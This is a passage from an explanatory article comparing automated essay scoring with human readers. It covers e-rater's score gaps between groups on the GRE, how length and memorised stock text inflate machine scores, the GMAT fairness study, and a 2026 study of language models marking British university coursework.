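This makes it possible to estimate how an extra human would have done at the machines' task:

| Set | Correlation between the two readers | Expected correlation of a third reader with their total | Correlation of the median machine with their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

On these sets, the median machine did about as well as another human reader would have. Nearly all of its apparent lead came from the easier target. The figures for exact agreement, however, understate how well the machines did relative to the readers. On set 1, a machine had to match the correct total out of 11 possible ones, while the readers only had to choose the same mark on a six-point scale.

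Set 2 is the only set that needs no adjustment, because the first reader's mark was the reference score and the second reader and the machines therefore had the same target. The second reader beat all nine machines on both exact agreement and QWK, for content and style as well as for grammar and spelling. This is the clearest result in the competition, although it comes from a single question.

Perelman also notes that 28 of the 81 QWK values for machines were below the usual minimum of 0.70, compared with one of the nine for pairs of readers. He adds that nine machines, nine sets of marks and five measures produced 405 results, so some were bound to look impressive by luck. But luck explains a high median less well than it explains one machine's high score.

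Shermis and Hamner reported no tests of statistical significance. When Inside Higher Ed asked Shermis about Perelman's critique in March 2013, he said most of it didn't add up and accused Perelman of sniping from the sidelines. But he conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, because he had accepted the companies' conditions for testing their software. By then Smarter Balanced, one of the two groups of states, had dropped its plan to have machines mark all the writing in its exams. It now planned for people to score 40% of the writing section, because the technology had improved more slowly than the group had hoped.

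The research team later released the raw scores from seven of the nine companies. Perelman reports that Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, analysed the results at length and concluded that the human readers had been more reliable than the machines. Both worked at ETS, which had entered the competition, so they had no obvious reason to play down the machines' results.

In 2015 the body that runs NAPLAN, Australia's national school tests, went further than the original claim, stating that every program in the competition had agreed with human markers better than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman checked this against the weakest entrant, the Lexile Writing Analyser. It had done worse than the human markers on every measure he compared, apart from two on set 8.

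### A scorer that only counts words

Even if every machine had matched the human readers, this would not show that the machines measured writing. Shermis accepted this in a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2014, where he wrote that accurate scores would not justify using a program if its features had no plausible connection to the skill being tested.

A program that only counts words is the usual example of a scorer that agrees well with human readers without being valid, as Attali and Burstein conceded. It would score concise writers too low and rambling ones too high, but if most good essays in a test are long, those errors would barely affect its average agreement.

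How well length predicts an essay's score depends on the test. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines results from several College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own tests at MIT. The correlations in the table are the square roots of Perelman's figures.

| Time allowed | Share of the variation in scores that length predicts | Correlation |
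|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One hour | About 20% | About 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

For 25-minute essays, a word count alone can therefore exceed the 0.70 that testers ask of a scoring program. Perelman thinks this is because people who must write immediately about something they have hardly considered differ mainly in how much they can produce. The tests also differed in other ways, such as their topics and students, so time may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the pattern fits a study of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, where length predicted only 1.7% of the variation in grades.

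A program can depend on length without explicitly counting words. E-rater's two most heavily weighted features, organisation and development, correlate strongly with the number of words. Perelman cites a 2008 study in which two ETS researchers found the link so strong that they could replace both features with a word count.

Length can be a reasonable sign of quality, since a longer essay may develop its ideas further. Agreement with human graders can't show whether a program is rewarding the ideas or the number of words.

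In the Australian trial, the Lexile program agreed closely with human markers on how good the pupils' ideas were and how well they addressed their audience, even though it measures the complexity of a text and takes no account of the question. This is probably because the trial gave pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 the same question. Older pupils tend to write more complex prose and have better ideas, so a program can predict the mark for ideas from the complexity of the prose.

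### Better tests than agreement

Attali and Burstein compared scores across two essays by the same student. This is a better test than agreement on a single essay, and e-rater did very well on it. But a program that only counts words might also do well, because a student who writes a long essay on one question probably writes a long one on the next.

A harder test is to compare scores with evidence of writing ability from outside the exam. As of 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of only two studies that did this. One found that scores from a rival program, IntelliMetric, agreed with teachers' judgments and multiple-choice writing tests about as well as human readers' scores did. The other was *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, by Powers and colleagues, from 2000.

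The study included about 900 prospective graduate students who had each written both kinds of GRE essay. They also handed in two pieces of coursework, which trained readers marked, and answered questions about their grades and their success as writers. The table shows how five of the nine outside measures correlated with the GRE essay scores.

| Outside measure | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | E-rater and one reader |
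|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for the coursework | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison of own writing with peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reported success with different kinds of writing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Achievements such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are unreliable. The marks for one piece of coursework correlated at only 0.40 with the marks for the other. This unreliability lowers the readers' correlations as well as e-rater's, but the readers still did better on nearly every measure. Two readers' scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in coursework marks, and e-rater's for about 6%. E-rater had come within one point of a reader more than nine times out of ten on the same kind of essays,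 and this high agreement hid the difference in what the scores could predict.

Powers and colleagues saw the results more favourably. The measures that correlated best with human scores generally also correlated best with e-rater's, which the researchers took as a sign that both scores reflect similar aspects of writing. They also thought that combining e-rater with one reader lost little compared with two readers. That is true for grades in writing courses, but for coursework a second reader raised the correlation by 0.07 and e-rater by only 0.02.

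E-rater was also at a disadvantage in this study because its scores were compressed and the researchers had only 101 to 149 essays for each question, when they normally trained it on at least 250. The study therefore shows that an early e-rater with too little training data was worse than the readers, but not how a better program would have done. In 1997 Landauer and colleagues had tested a program that compares the vocabulary of essays, checking its scores against a short-answer test of the writers' knowledge of the topic. The program's scores correlated with that test at 0.81 and human scores at 0.70, so a machine can beat readers when the outside measure is knowledge.

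### The case against trusting human readers

So far the human marks have served as the standard, but human readers are unreliable. Suppose many readers would give an essay 3.4 on average. One reader gives it a 4 and a machine gives it a 3. The machine's score differs from the reader's, but it is closer to the average.

In practice, a program can agree with a human reader more closely than a second reader does. In 1997 Nancy Petersen reported results, summarised by Powers and colleagues, for Page's program on essays by prospective teachers. The typical correlation was 0.65 between two readers and 0.72 between the program and a reader. This can happen because a comparison of two readers contains the chance errors of both, while a comparison of a reader with a machine may contain only one reader's. Attali and Burstein were therefore mistaken when they wrote that a machine could never exceed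 the agreement between two readers.

The same figures can be used to estimate how closely the program and a single reader each match the average of many readers. If two readers correlate at 0.65, either of them should correlate with that average at the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81. Dividing the program's 0.72 by 0.81 gives about 0.89. Provided that its errors were unrelated to the chance errors of individual readers, Page's program therefore predicted the average better than any single reader did.

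E-rater is also more consistent than a single reader. When Attali and Burstein compared scores on two essays by each student, e-rater's scores correlated at 0.59 and the average of two human readers' scores at 0.58. A single reader's scores had a lower correlation than e-rater's in six of the seven school grades. Bennett and Bejar (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Validity and Automated Scoring*, warned against treating human ratings as the standard for judging automated scores. If the ratings are flawed, adjusting a program to match them more closely may make it worse.

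This is a strong argument against dismissing a program because it disagrees with one person. It doesn't justify using the word counter, however, because averaging many readers' scores removes only their chance errors and keeps any preference they share. If readers of 25-minute essays give too much credit for length, the average of a thousand readers will too, and so will a program that matches that average perfectly.

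Length may predict scores so well partly because of how testers made readers more consistent. In the early twentieth century, American college entrance exams gave students an hour and a choice of questions, and readers often disagreed about the results. After the Second World War, testers got readers to agree by setting a single question, giving readers a common scale and severely limiting the writing time. Perelman argues that the short time limit also made length such a good predictor of the score.

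## GRE scores that differed between groups of test-takers

Since the 1990s, ETS has looked for groups whose essays e-rater scores too high or too low. The largest gap it reported was on the GRE, where e-rater scored essays from mainland China about half a point higher than human readers did.

### Early results on non-native speakers

In 1999, Burstein and Chodorow tested an early version of e-rater on 1,138 essays from the Test of Written English (*Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*). Most of the writers spoke Arabic, Chinese or Spanish as their first language. E-rater's score was within one point of the human score on 92% of the essays, which was typical of its results on other tests. Giving every essay a 4 would have been within one point on 84%.

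The averages for each language differed more. E-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 points lower than the readers did on one question and 0.38 lower on the other. It scored Arabic speakers about 0.15 lower on both, and Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 higher. The gaps for Spanish speakers were 0.26 and 0.45 standard deviations, well over the limit of 0.10 that ETS later applied to groups. Burstein and Chodorow considered all these differences small because they were only a fraction of a point and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between languages. But a program could score every Spanish speaker a third of a point lower than the readers did and still come within one point of them nearly every time.

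### A gap of half a point for mainland China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human readers on 113 GRE issue questions and 139 argument questions. A short version in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) gives the sample as about 3,000 essays for each task, but the real number may be much larger. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali used up to 3,000 essays for each question in a related study, and a total of 3,000 for each task would probably include only about a dozen essays by American Indian men, a group whose average they discuss.

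E-rater and human readers gave most groups almost the same average scores. On issue essays, e-rater's scores agreed with a reader's more closely than a second reader's did, for both sexes and every American ethnic group. Among the foreign countries with the most candidates, mainland China was the only clear exception. Readers gave its issue essays an average of 3.29 out of 6, and e-rater gave them 3.74. E-rater also scored argument essays from mainland China higher than readers did, but by a smaller margin.

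Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for the cause. An early version of their work, from 2011, used essays that candidates wrote between July 2009 and February 2010, with 1,000 for each question. These are the averages for the issue task:

| Group | Essays | Readers | E-rater | Gap in standard deviations |
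|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
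| American Indian | 771 | 3.29 | 3.28 | −0.03 |

(A plus sign means that e-rater scored higher. ETS's own table labels the subtraction the other way round, but its figures run in this direction.)

The gap for mainland China is nearly seven times the limit, and every other group's gap is within it. Measured in points, the mainland China gap is 0.45, the same as in the 2012 study. The other groups' gaps run in both directions, so e-rater was not marking down every minority.

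An overall average would have hidden these differences. When ETS evaluated e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the average gap between e-rater and human scores across all candidates was 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. For candidates from mainland China, the gap was as large as 0.60. ETS responded by using e-rater only to check human scores, so the gap did not affect candidates' results.

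### Memorised passages

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that the score difference came from coaching schools in mainland China, which encourage candidates to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. Human readers are trained to give off-topic text a low score, but e-rater is worse at detecting it.

ETS researchers call some of this text "shell", meaning language that organises claims and evidence rather than stating them (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012, *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*). An invented example is "While the statement above may appear persuasive at first glance, a closer examination reveals several considerations that complicate the picture." Nearly every essay needs a little shell, but this sentence would fit any issue question, so a candidate can learn it months before the exam.

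Stock passages improve several of e-rater's features at once. They make the essay longer, which raises the scores for organisation and development, and they can contain impressive words. They also lower the measured error rate, because e-rater counts errors relative to length. If a candidate makes 11 errors in 300 words, e-rater V.2 adds one to the error count and gets 12/300, or 4 per 100 words. Adding 200 memorised words with no mistakes reduces this to 12/500, or 2.4 per 100, although the candidate's own English is no better.

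The essays from mainland China fit this explanation. Compared with all candidates, these writers produced longer issue essays with better organisation scores and more sophisticated vocabulary, but they also made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics.

Bridgeman and colleagues found further support in Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin but e-rater's scores were close to the readers'. They concluded that the cause was cultural rather than linguistic. They also expected memorised text to be harder to use when critiquing a particular argument, which would explain why the gap was smaller on that task.

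Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. A 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report found that e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL scores for test-takers from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea as well as mainland China, so the contrast with Taiwan may be specific to the GRE. Also, some stock text suits any critique, such as "The author's conclusion rests on a number of unexamined assumptions."

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested whether shell, or stock text, affected GRE scores. They built a program to detect shell, ran it on more than 200,000 essays and confirmed that its results matched the judgments of two scoring experts. They then had a selection of essays rescored and found no evidence that shell had affected the original scores. This fits the idea that readers recognize stock text and aren't fooled by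 it, but it doesn't show that shell fooled e-rater.

A simpler explanation is that e-rater gives too much credit for length, whether or not the words come from stock passages. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite a 2010 finding that length accounted for about 60% of the variation in e-rater's scores. A researcher could separate the two explanations by taking essays of equal length from mainland China and checking whether e-rater overrates those with stock passages more than those without.

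### Adding up features and applying rules

In the 2011 version, Ramineni and Williamson also had five expert readers rescore essays on which e-rater and the original readers disagreed most. These were 90 issue essays from mainland China and 313 argument essays by African Americans and by candidates from mainland China and Taiwan. E-rater appeared to be too lenient on language errors, to overvalue length and sometimes to undervalue content.

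The researchers also noticed that the readers seemed to follow conditional rules, of the form "if the essay does this, it can't get more than that", rather than adding up weighted features as e-rater does.

An invented example shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose a program rates an essay from 1 to 6 on each of three features: length and organisation (weighted 0.5), vocabulary (0.2) and grammar (0.3). A reader gives no more than a 3 to an essay that barely deals with the question, however well written, and at least a 4 to an essay with sound reasoning, as long as its errors don't obscure the meaning.

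| | Long essay made of stock passages | Ordinary essay | Short essay with good reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and organisation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Vocabulary | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Grammar | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Program's score** | **5.1** | **4.0** | **3.3** |
| Deals with the question | Barely | Adequately | Well |
| **Reader's score** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

The program's and the reader's scores agree on the ordinary essay but differ by more than two points on the stock essay, which the program ranks first and the reader ranks last.

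Adding the missing feature would only partly fix this, just as measuring coherence only partly dealt with BABEL essays. If the program also rated how well an essay deals with the question, and gave that rating a fifth of the total weight, the stock essay would get a 1 for it. Its score would fall to 0.8 × 5.1 + 0.2 × 1, or about 4.3, which is still more than a point above the reader's score.

A program can learn conditional rules instead of weights. Burstein and Chodorow mention that ETS was trying this in 1999 with regression trees, which sort essays by a series of questions about their features. The trees did not improve e-rater's performance in preliminary tests, perhaps because its best features rose steadily with the score anyway. The tests did not show whether trees would help with particular groups. A rule that matters mainly for essays from mainland China would affect about 4% of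 the essays in the 2009–10 sample, so it could close most of a large gap for those essays while barely changing the overall agreement.

In 2019 Motherboard reported gaps of 1.3 and 0.81 points, which may come from the same research. Neither figure matches ETS's averages for whole groups, whether in points or in standard deviations. The largest of those averages, for mainland China, is 0.45 points or 0.68 standard deviations. Motherboard's figures more likely describe the essays that the researchers had picked because the disagreement was greatest. If so, the gaps are in points on the six-point scale, but they are weak evidence about a typical candidate.

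### The opposite pattern for African American candidates

E-rater scored African American candidates lower than human readers did, mostly on the argument task. In the 2012 study, these candidates' argument essays averaged about 3.3 from the readers and about 3.1 from e-rater. In the essays from 2006 and 2007, the gap on that task was as large as 0.18 standard deviations.

The gap between e-rater's and readers' scores was much smaller for African Americans than for test-takers from mainland China, but together the two errors reversed the order of the groups. In the 2009–10 data, African Americans' argument essays averaged slightly higher than those from mainland China when readers scored them, and lower when e-rater did.

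The short essay in the example shows one way this could happen. On an argument question, a candidate can explain the flaws well in a few plain sentences. A human reader rewards the reasoning, while e-rater gives the essay less credit because it has little development and ordinary vocabulary. The experts' comments about length and content are consistent with this, but they covered all three groups together, so they are only indirect evidence about African American writers.

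Dialect is another possible cause. E-rater's check for unusual word pairs may count some features of African American English as mistakes that a human reader would overlook. But this should lower scores on both tasks, and on issue essays Bridgeman and colleagues found only a slight gap for African American men and mentioned none for women. This suggests that dialect is not the main cause.

### The evidence from the GMAT

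Another testing organisation found no gaps large enough to cause concern. The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, used the scoring program IntelliMetric alongside a human reader. After a British candidate complained that the program might penalise British English, *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009), a report by the council that runs the test, examined this possibility and made five other comparisons.

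Guo started with 104,332 people who took the test in 2006 and drew a random sample of 300 from each group of interest. For each person in the sample, he looked for a similar person outside the group, using ten characteristics that included the human essay score, other test scores, university grades, age and work experience. Because it is almost impossible to find someone who matches on all ten, he used a statistical model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group from these characteristics, and matched people on that probability.

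The table shows how far each group's average was above or below that of its matches, on a scale of 0 to 6.

| Group and comparison | Human score | IntelliMetric score |
|---|---|---|
| Other native speakers v. speakers of US English | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Second-language v. native speakers | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Women v. men | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Asian American v. white | +0.01 | +0.01 or +0.1 |
| African American v. white | +0.02 | −0.05 |
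| Latino v. white | +0.02 | +0.02 |

No difference in IntelliMetric's scores was statistically significant, and Guo concluded that the program was fair to all six groups. The size of the gap for Asian Americans is unclear, because the report's text gives it as 0.01 but the averages are 5.1 and 5.0. The significance test fits the larger gap, since it gave a 10% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. For a gap of 0.01, the probability would be well over 50%.

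The study is good evidence against large penalties for these groups, including the one the British candidate feared, but weaker evidence against gaps as small as most of those on the GRE. Guo designed it to detect a difference of 0.2 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations, while ETS's limit for groups was 0.10 standard deviations. Relative to white candidates, IntelliMetric placed African Americans 0.07 points lower than readers did. The same calculation for e-rater on GRE issue essays gives 0.04. With only 300 people in each group, the GMAT figure of 0.07 could easily be due to chance, but the two studies don't contradict each other.

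The study would not have detected a problem like the one with mainland China either, because Guo put all second-language writers in one group. If a fifth of them came from mainland China and IntelliMetric overrated those writers by 0.45 points, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.09. IntelliMetric could plausibly have this problem, since Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2006 finding that length accounted for 85% of the variation in its scores. Guo also removed essays on which the human and IntelliMetric scores were more than a point apart, because a further human score had replaced IntelliMetric's or reduced its weight. An unfair machine score would be easiest to see in those essays.

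### Is the machine wrong, or are the readers?

Guo assumed that the human scores were unbiased. Ramineni and Williamson instead asked whether the gaps came from faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both. They found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the human readers.

The readers' scores for mainland China look unusually close together. Their standard deviation was 0.58, and the next lowest for any group in the GRE table was 0.72. The average score was 2.96, so about two-thirds of the essays got a 3 if nearly all the others got a 2 or a 4. E-rater's scores for the same essays had a standard deviation of 0.76.

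The readers may have been right to give many of these essays a 3 if the scoring criteria limit essays that are generic or full of errors to that score. But readers who mark hundreds of essays may learn to recognise the coached style and give it a 3 out of habit, without noticing which essays are better. E-rater's scores would then be too high on average but might still identify some good essays that the readers missed. Comparing both sets of scores with the candidates' later writing at university would help to settle this.

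The experts who rescored the essays mostly found fault with e-rater, but they had the same kind of training as the original readers and may share their habits. Bejar and colleagues did find that the original readers had been too lenient, because the essays got lower marks when the researchers had them rescored. Equal leniency can't explain a gap between groups, because e-rater learned from the same lenient scores. But if the readers were more lenient towards some groups, part of the gap would be their error.

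For test-takers from mainland China, the evidence suggests that e-rater is mainly responsible for the gap between its scores and those of human readers. It gives credit for length and vocabulary whether or not an essay answers the question, which no reasonable scoring guide would allow. The cause is less clear for African American test-takers, because their gap is small enough that a modest difference in the readers' leniency could explain much of it.

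### Why a correction can hurt someone else

Bridgeman has said that a correction for one group is likely to hurt another. This may be because ETS sets e-rater's average to match the readers', so lowering one group's scores means raising everyone else's. This effect is tiny. In the 2009–10 sample, the surplus for mainland China was about 1,800 points (4,005 essays times 0.45), or less than 0.02 points for each of the other essays.

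The more serious problem is that e-rater uses the same weights for everyone. In the invented example, ETS might try to reduce the stock essay's score by lowering the weight for length from 0.5 to 0.3 and raising the weight for grammar from 0.3 to 0.5. The score falls from 5.1 to 4.5, which is still far too high. Another candidate, from a different country, makes many mistakes but has memorised nothing, and their essay gets 4 for length, 2 for vocabulary and 2 for grammar. The old weights give it a 3.0, which is correct if the readers also gave it a 3, but the new weights reduce it to 2.6.

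ETS could instead subtract 0.45 points from every essay written in mainland China. This would remove the average gap without affecting scores elsewhere, but it would penalise candidates there who wrote every word themselves, and those who had memorised the most would still outscore them.

Bridgeman's remark applies less to a fix that targets the text itself. ETS has developed software that finds passages closely resembling those in other candidates' essays. It can detect memorised paragraphs in essays from any country without flagging original work, though coaching schools could evade it by giving each student a differently worded version.

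## Language models marking coursework at three British universities

ETS could look for the cause of e-rater's errors in its list of features and weights. A prompted language model has no such list, so researchers have to infer how it marks from the marks it gives. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, using 761 psychology assignments that students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University (Manchester Met) had submitted for their degrees. Staff had already marked the assignments, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again in March 2026.

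British universities mark out of 100, but most marks fall within a narrow range. A mark of 70 or more is first class, the 60s are upper second, the 50s lower second and the 40s third, and anything below 40 is a fail. These three universities allow only certain marks, so an upper second must be 62, 65 or 68.

Corsi and colleagues gave the models one assignment at a time and no marked examples, which is probably how a lecturer would use a chatbot. They chose a prompt for each model using 153 of the assignments, then tested the models on the other 608.

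### How closely the models agreed with staff

The table shows results for the best single model at each university and for an average of all three. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error in marks, which counts large errors more heavily. The last row is the standard deviation of the human marks, which equals the typical error of a marker who gives every student the average mark.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
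|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| QWK, best single model | 0.609 (GPT) | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.334 (Claude) |
| QWK, best average of the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Typical error, weighted average of the three | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Typical error, same mark for everyone | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

No model reached the usual minimum QWK of 0.70 at any of the universities. Corsi and colleagues also compared the models with pairs of human markers from earlier studies of British university marking. The pairs' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. GPT's marks correlated with the Cambridge staff's at 0.67, well within that range. The best single models at Nottingham and Manchester Met were just below it, at 0.46 and 0.43.

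The last two rows look worse for the models. At Nottingham and Manchester Met, the averaged machine marks were only slightly closer to the staff's marks than giving everyone the same mark would have been. Claude and GPT on their own did worse than that at Nottingham, with typical errors of 7.6. Yet the prompts had given the models the rough share of students who got each class of mark. The models could still partly tell better work from worse, so their QWK was above zero.

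Cambridge assignments were easier for the models to mark partly because over half had marks in the 60s, where the models were most accurate. But the mix of marks explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Met. Even on assignments that staff marked in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. The Cambridge assignments were all exam essays, while Manchester Met's included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. However, the type of assignment did not predict the size of the error within a university. Staff at Manchester Met may also have marked less consistently, but nobody can check this because each assignment had only one agreed mark.

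These results are fairly typical. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and was above 0.30 in most of the studies that reported it. Other studies reported correlations instead, many of them between 0.50 and 0.80. Li and colleagues calculated no overall average because the studies reported their results so differently. Half of the studies used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, both now long out of date. Only seven covered essays that tested knowledge of a subject.

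### Weak work up, strong work down

All three models pulled marks towards the middle at all three universities:

| Mark from staff | Average machine mark minus staff mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

A loss of 11.9 marks would lower a first-class 72 to 60.1, at the bottom of the upper second class. When staff marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average.

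These figures exaggerate the compression, because a human mark is partly luck. Suppose that two staff members' marks correlate at 0.7 and that the average mark is 63. An assignment that got 45 probably had some bad luck, and many markers would on average give it about 50 (63 − 0.7 × 18). A perfect marker would therefore seem to overmark it by 5, and would seem to undermark assignments that got very high marks.

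The spread of the marks is a safer guide. The standard deviation of the machine marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. A perfect marker's marks would also have a smaller spread than one person's, because they would contain no random error. If two human markers correlate at 0.7, the ratio for a perfect marker would be the square root of 0.7, or 0.84. If they correlate at 0.5, it would be 0.71. Claude's 0.83 at Nottingham may therefore involve no compression, but Gemini's 0.46 at Cambridge is far too low for random error in the human marks to explain.

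Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, removed the effect of luck by using essays with two independent human marks. He sorted the essays by the first reader's mark and compared the machine's mark with the second reader's. The first reader's luck should not carry over to the second reader's mark, so any compression that remains is real. The results for 11 models on four sets of school essays from the 2012 competition suggest that compression is common but depends on the task. On sets 1 and 7, all 11 models overvalued weak essays relative to strong ones. Set 2 showed no compression, and on set 8, made up of long narratives, the typical model spread the essays out more than the second reader did.

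### Why three models were hardly better than one

Universities sometimes have two people mark the same work, because their chance errors partly cancel out. Averaging several models should help in the same way, but only if the models make different mistakes. If three markers each have errors of typical size $\sigma$ and any two markers' errors correlate at $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

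$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

Averaging three markers cuts the error by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), but by only about 3% if their errors correlate at 0.90. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the three models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93.

All three models marked too high or all three marked too low on 63.4% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 18.8%. The marks also barely changed when the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, so asking the same model again would not have reduced the errors.

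Part of this overlap comes from the human marks. If a lecturer was too harsh on an assignment, the marks from all three models will seem too generous. Corsi and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlations, in effect comparing only assignments with the same human mark, and still got 0.74 to 0.78. They take this as evidence of shared bias, but it could also mean that all three models detected real merits or faults that the lecturer missed. Several independent human marks for each assignment would settle the question, but these assignments have only one each.

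Agreement between models is poor evidence that a mark is right. The three models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the staff. A university that checks Claude's marks with GPT will find few disagreements, even on work that both models have marked too low.

### Adding marks and stretching them

Some of these errors are easy to correct. All three models were too harsh on average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks. Corsi and colleagues used the 153 assignments to estimate two corrections for each model and then applied them to the other 608. The first adds the same number of marks to every assignment. The second stretches the machine marks until their average and spread match those of the human marks. For Claude, the results were:

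| Claude's marks | QWK | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| With 3.9 marks added | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Stretched to the human average and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

Adding marks improved both QWK and the average error. Stretching the marks raised QWK further but made the average error worse than with no adjustment.

This happens because stretching enlarges the model's mistakes along with the real differences it has found. Once the averages match, the squared error depends on the correlation $r$ between machine and human marks and on $k$, the machine's spread divided by the human one:

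$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \sigma_H^2\,(1 + k^2 - 2kr)$$

The error is smallest when $k$ equals $r$, so a marker who is often wrong has the smallest error by staying near the middle. QWK is highest when $k$ is 1. At Manchester Met, the averaged machine marks had a correlation of about 0.39 with the staff's marks and a $k$ of about 0.52, so they were slightly too spread out to minimise the error. The formula gives a typical error of 10.4 marks before stretching them to $k = 1$ and 12.4 after, which is worse than the 11.2 from giving everyone the same mark.

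E-rater does the same stretching as its last step, but this does less harm because e-rater's scores correlate more closely with the human ones. For these three models, compression largely results from weak agreement with staff, and a university that rescaled the marks to remove it would move many students further from the mark that staff gave them.

### What the wording of the prompt changed

Before the main test, Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on each model. They combined three options for each of three parts of the prompt:

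- The marking criteria: none, a short summary of each class, or the university's full rubric.
- Information about marks: none, the share of students in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch their marks in the middle.
- The method: give a mark directly, consider each criterion first, or choose the class first and then a mark within it.

| Model | Typical error, best prompt | Typical error, worst prompt | Part with the largest effect |
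|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.5 | 11.7 | The method |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 11.9 | The marking criteria |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 9.5 | None reliably |

The full rubric helped none of the models, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. Telling the models how many students got each class reduced Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a mark but had no effect on GPT's. Warning the models against bunching marks and asking them to use the full scale improved no model's accuracy, and it made Claude and GPT, which were already too harsh, mark even lower.

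The best prompt at one university was often a poor choice at another. This may be partly chance, since Cambridge had only 27 assignments for comparing prompts and Nottingham had 32. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, compared the best and worst combinations of model and prompt at each university. At one university, the typical error was 5.8 for the best combination and 10.9 for the worst, while giving everyone the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. These extremes overstate the difference a university should expect on new work, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results.

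Other studies also report conflicting results on rubrics. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave Llama 3.1 70B either a full rubric or just the name of each quality and the scale. The full rubric raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave one overall score to American school essays. When it gave six separate scores to essays by English learners, the full rubric lowered QWK from 0.32 to 0.24.

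### Harsh and lenient models

The three models in the university study differed in severity by only a few marks. Sunkavalli found much larger differences among 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The main test used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, which scores essays from 0 to 1,000. These are four of the models:

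| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

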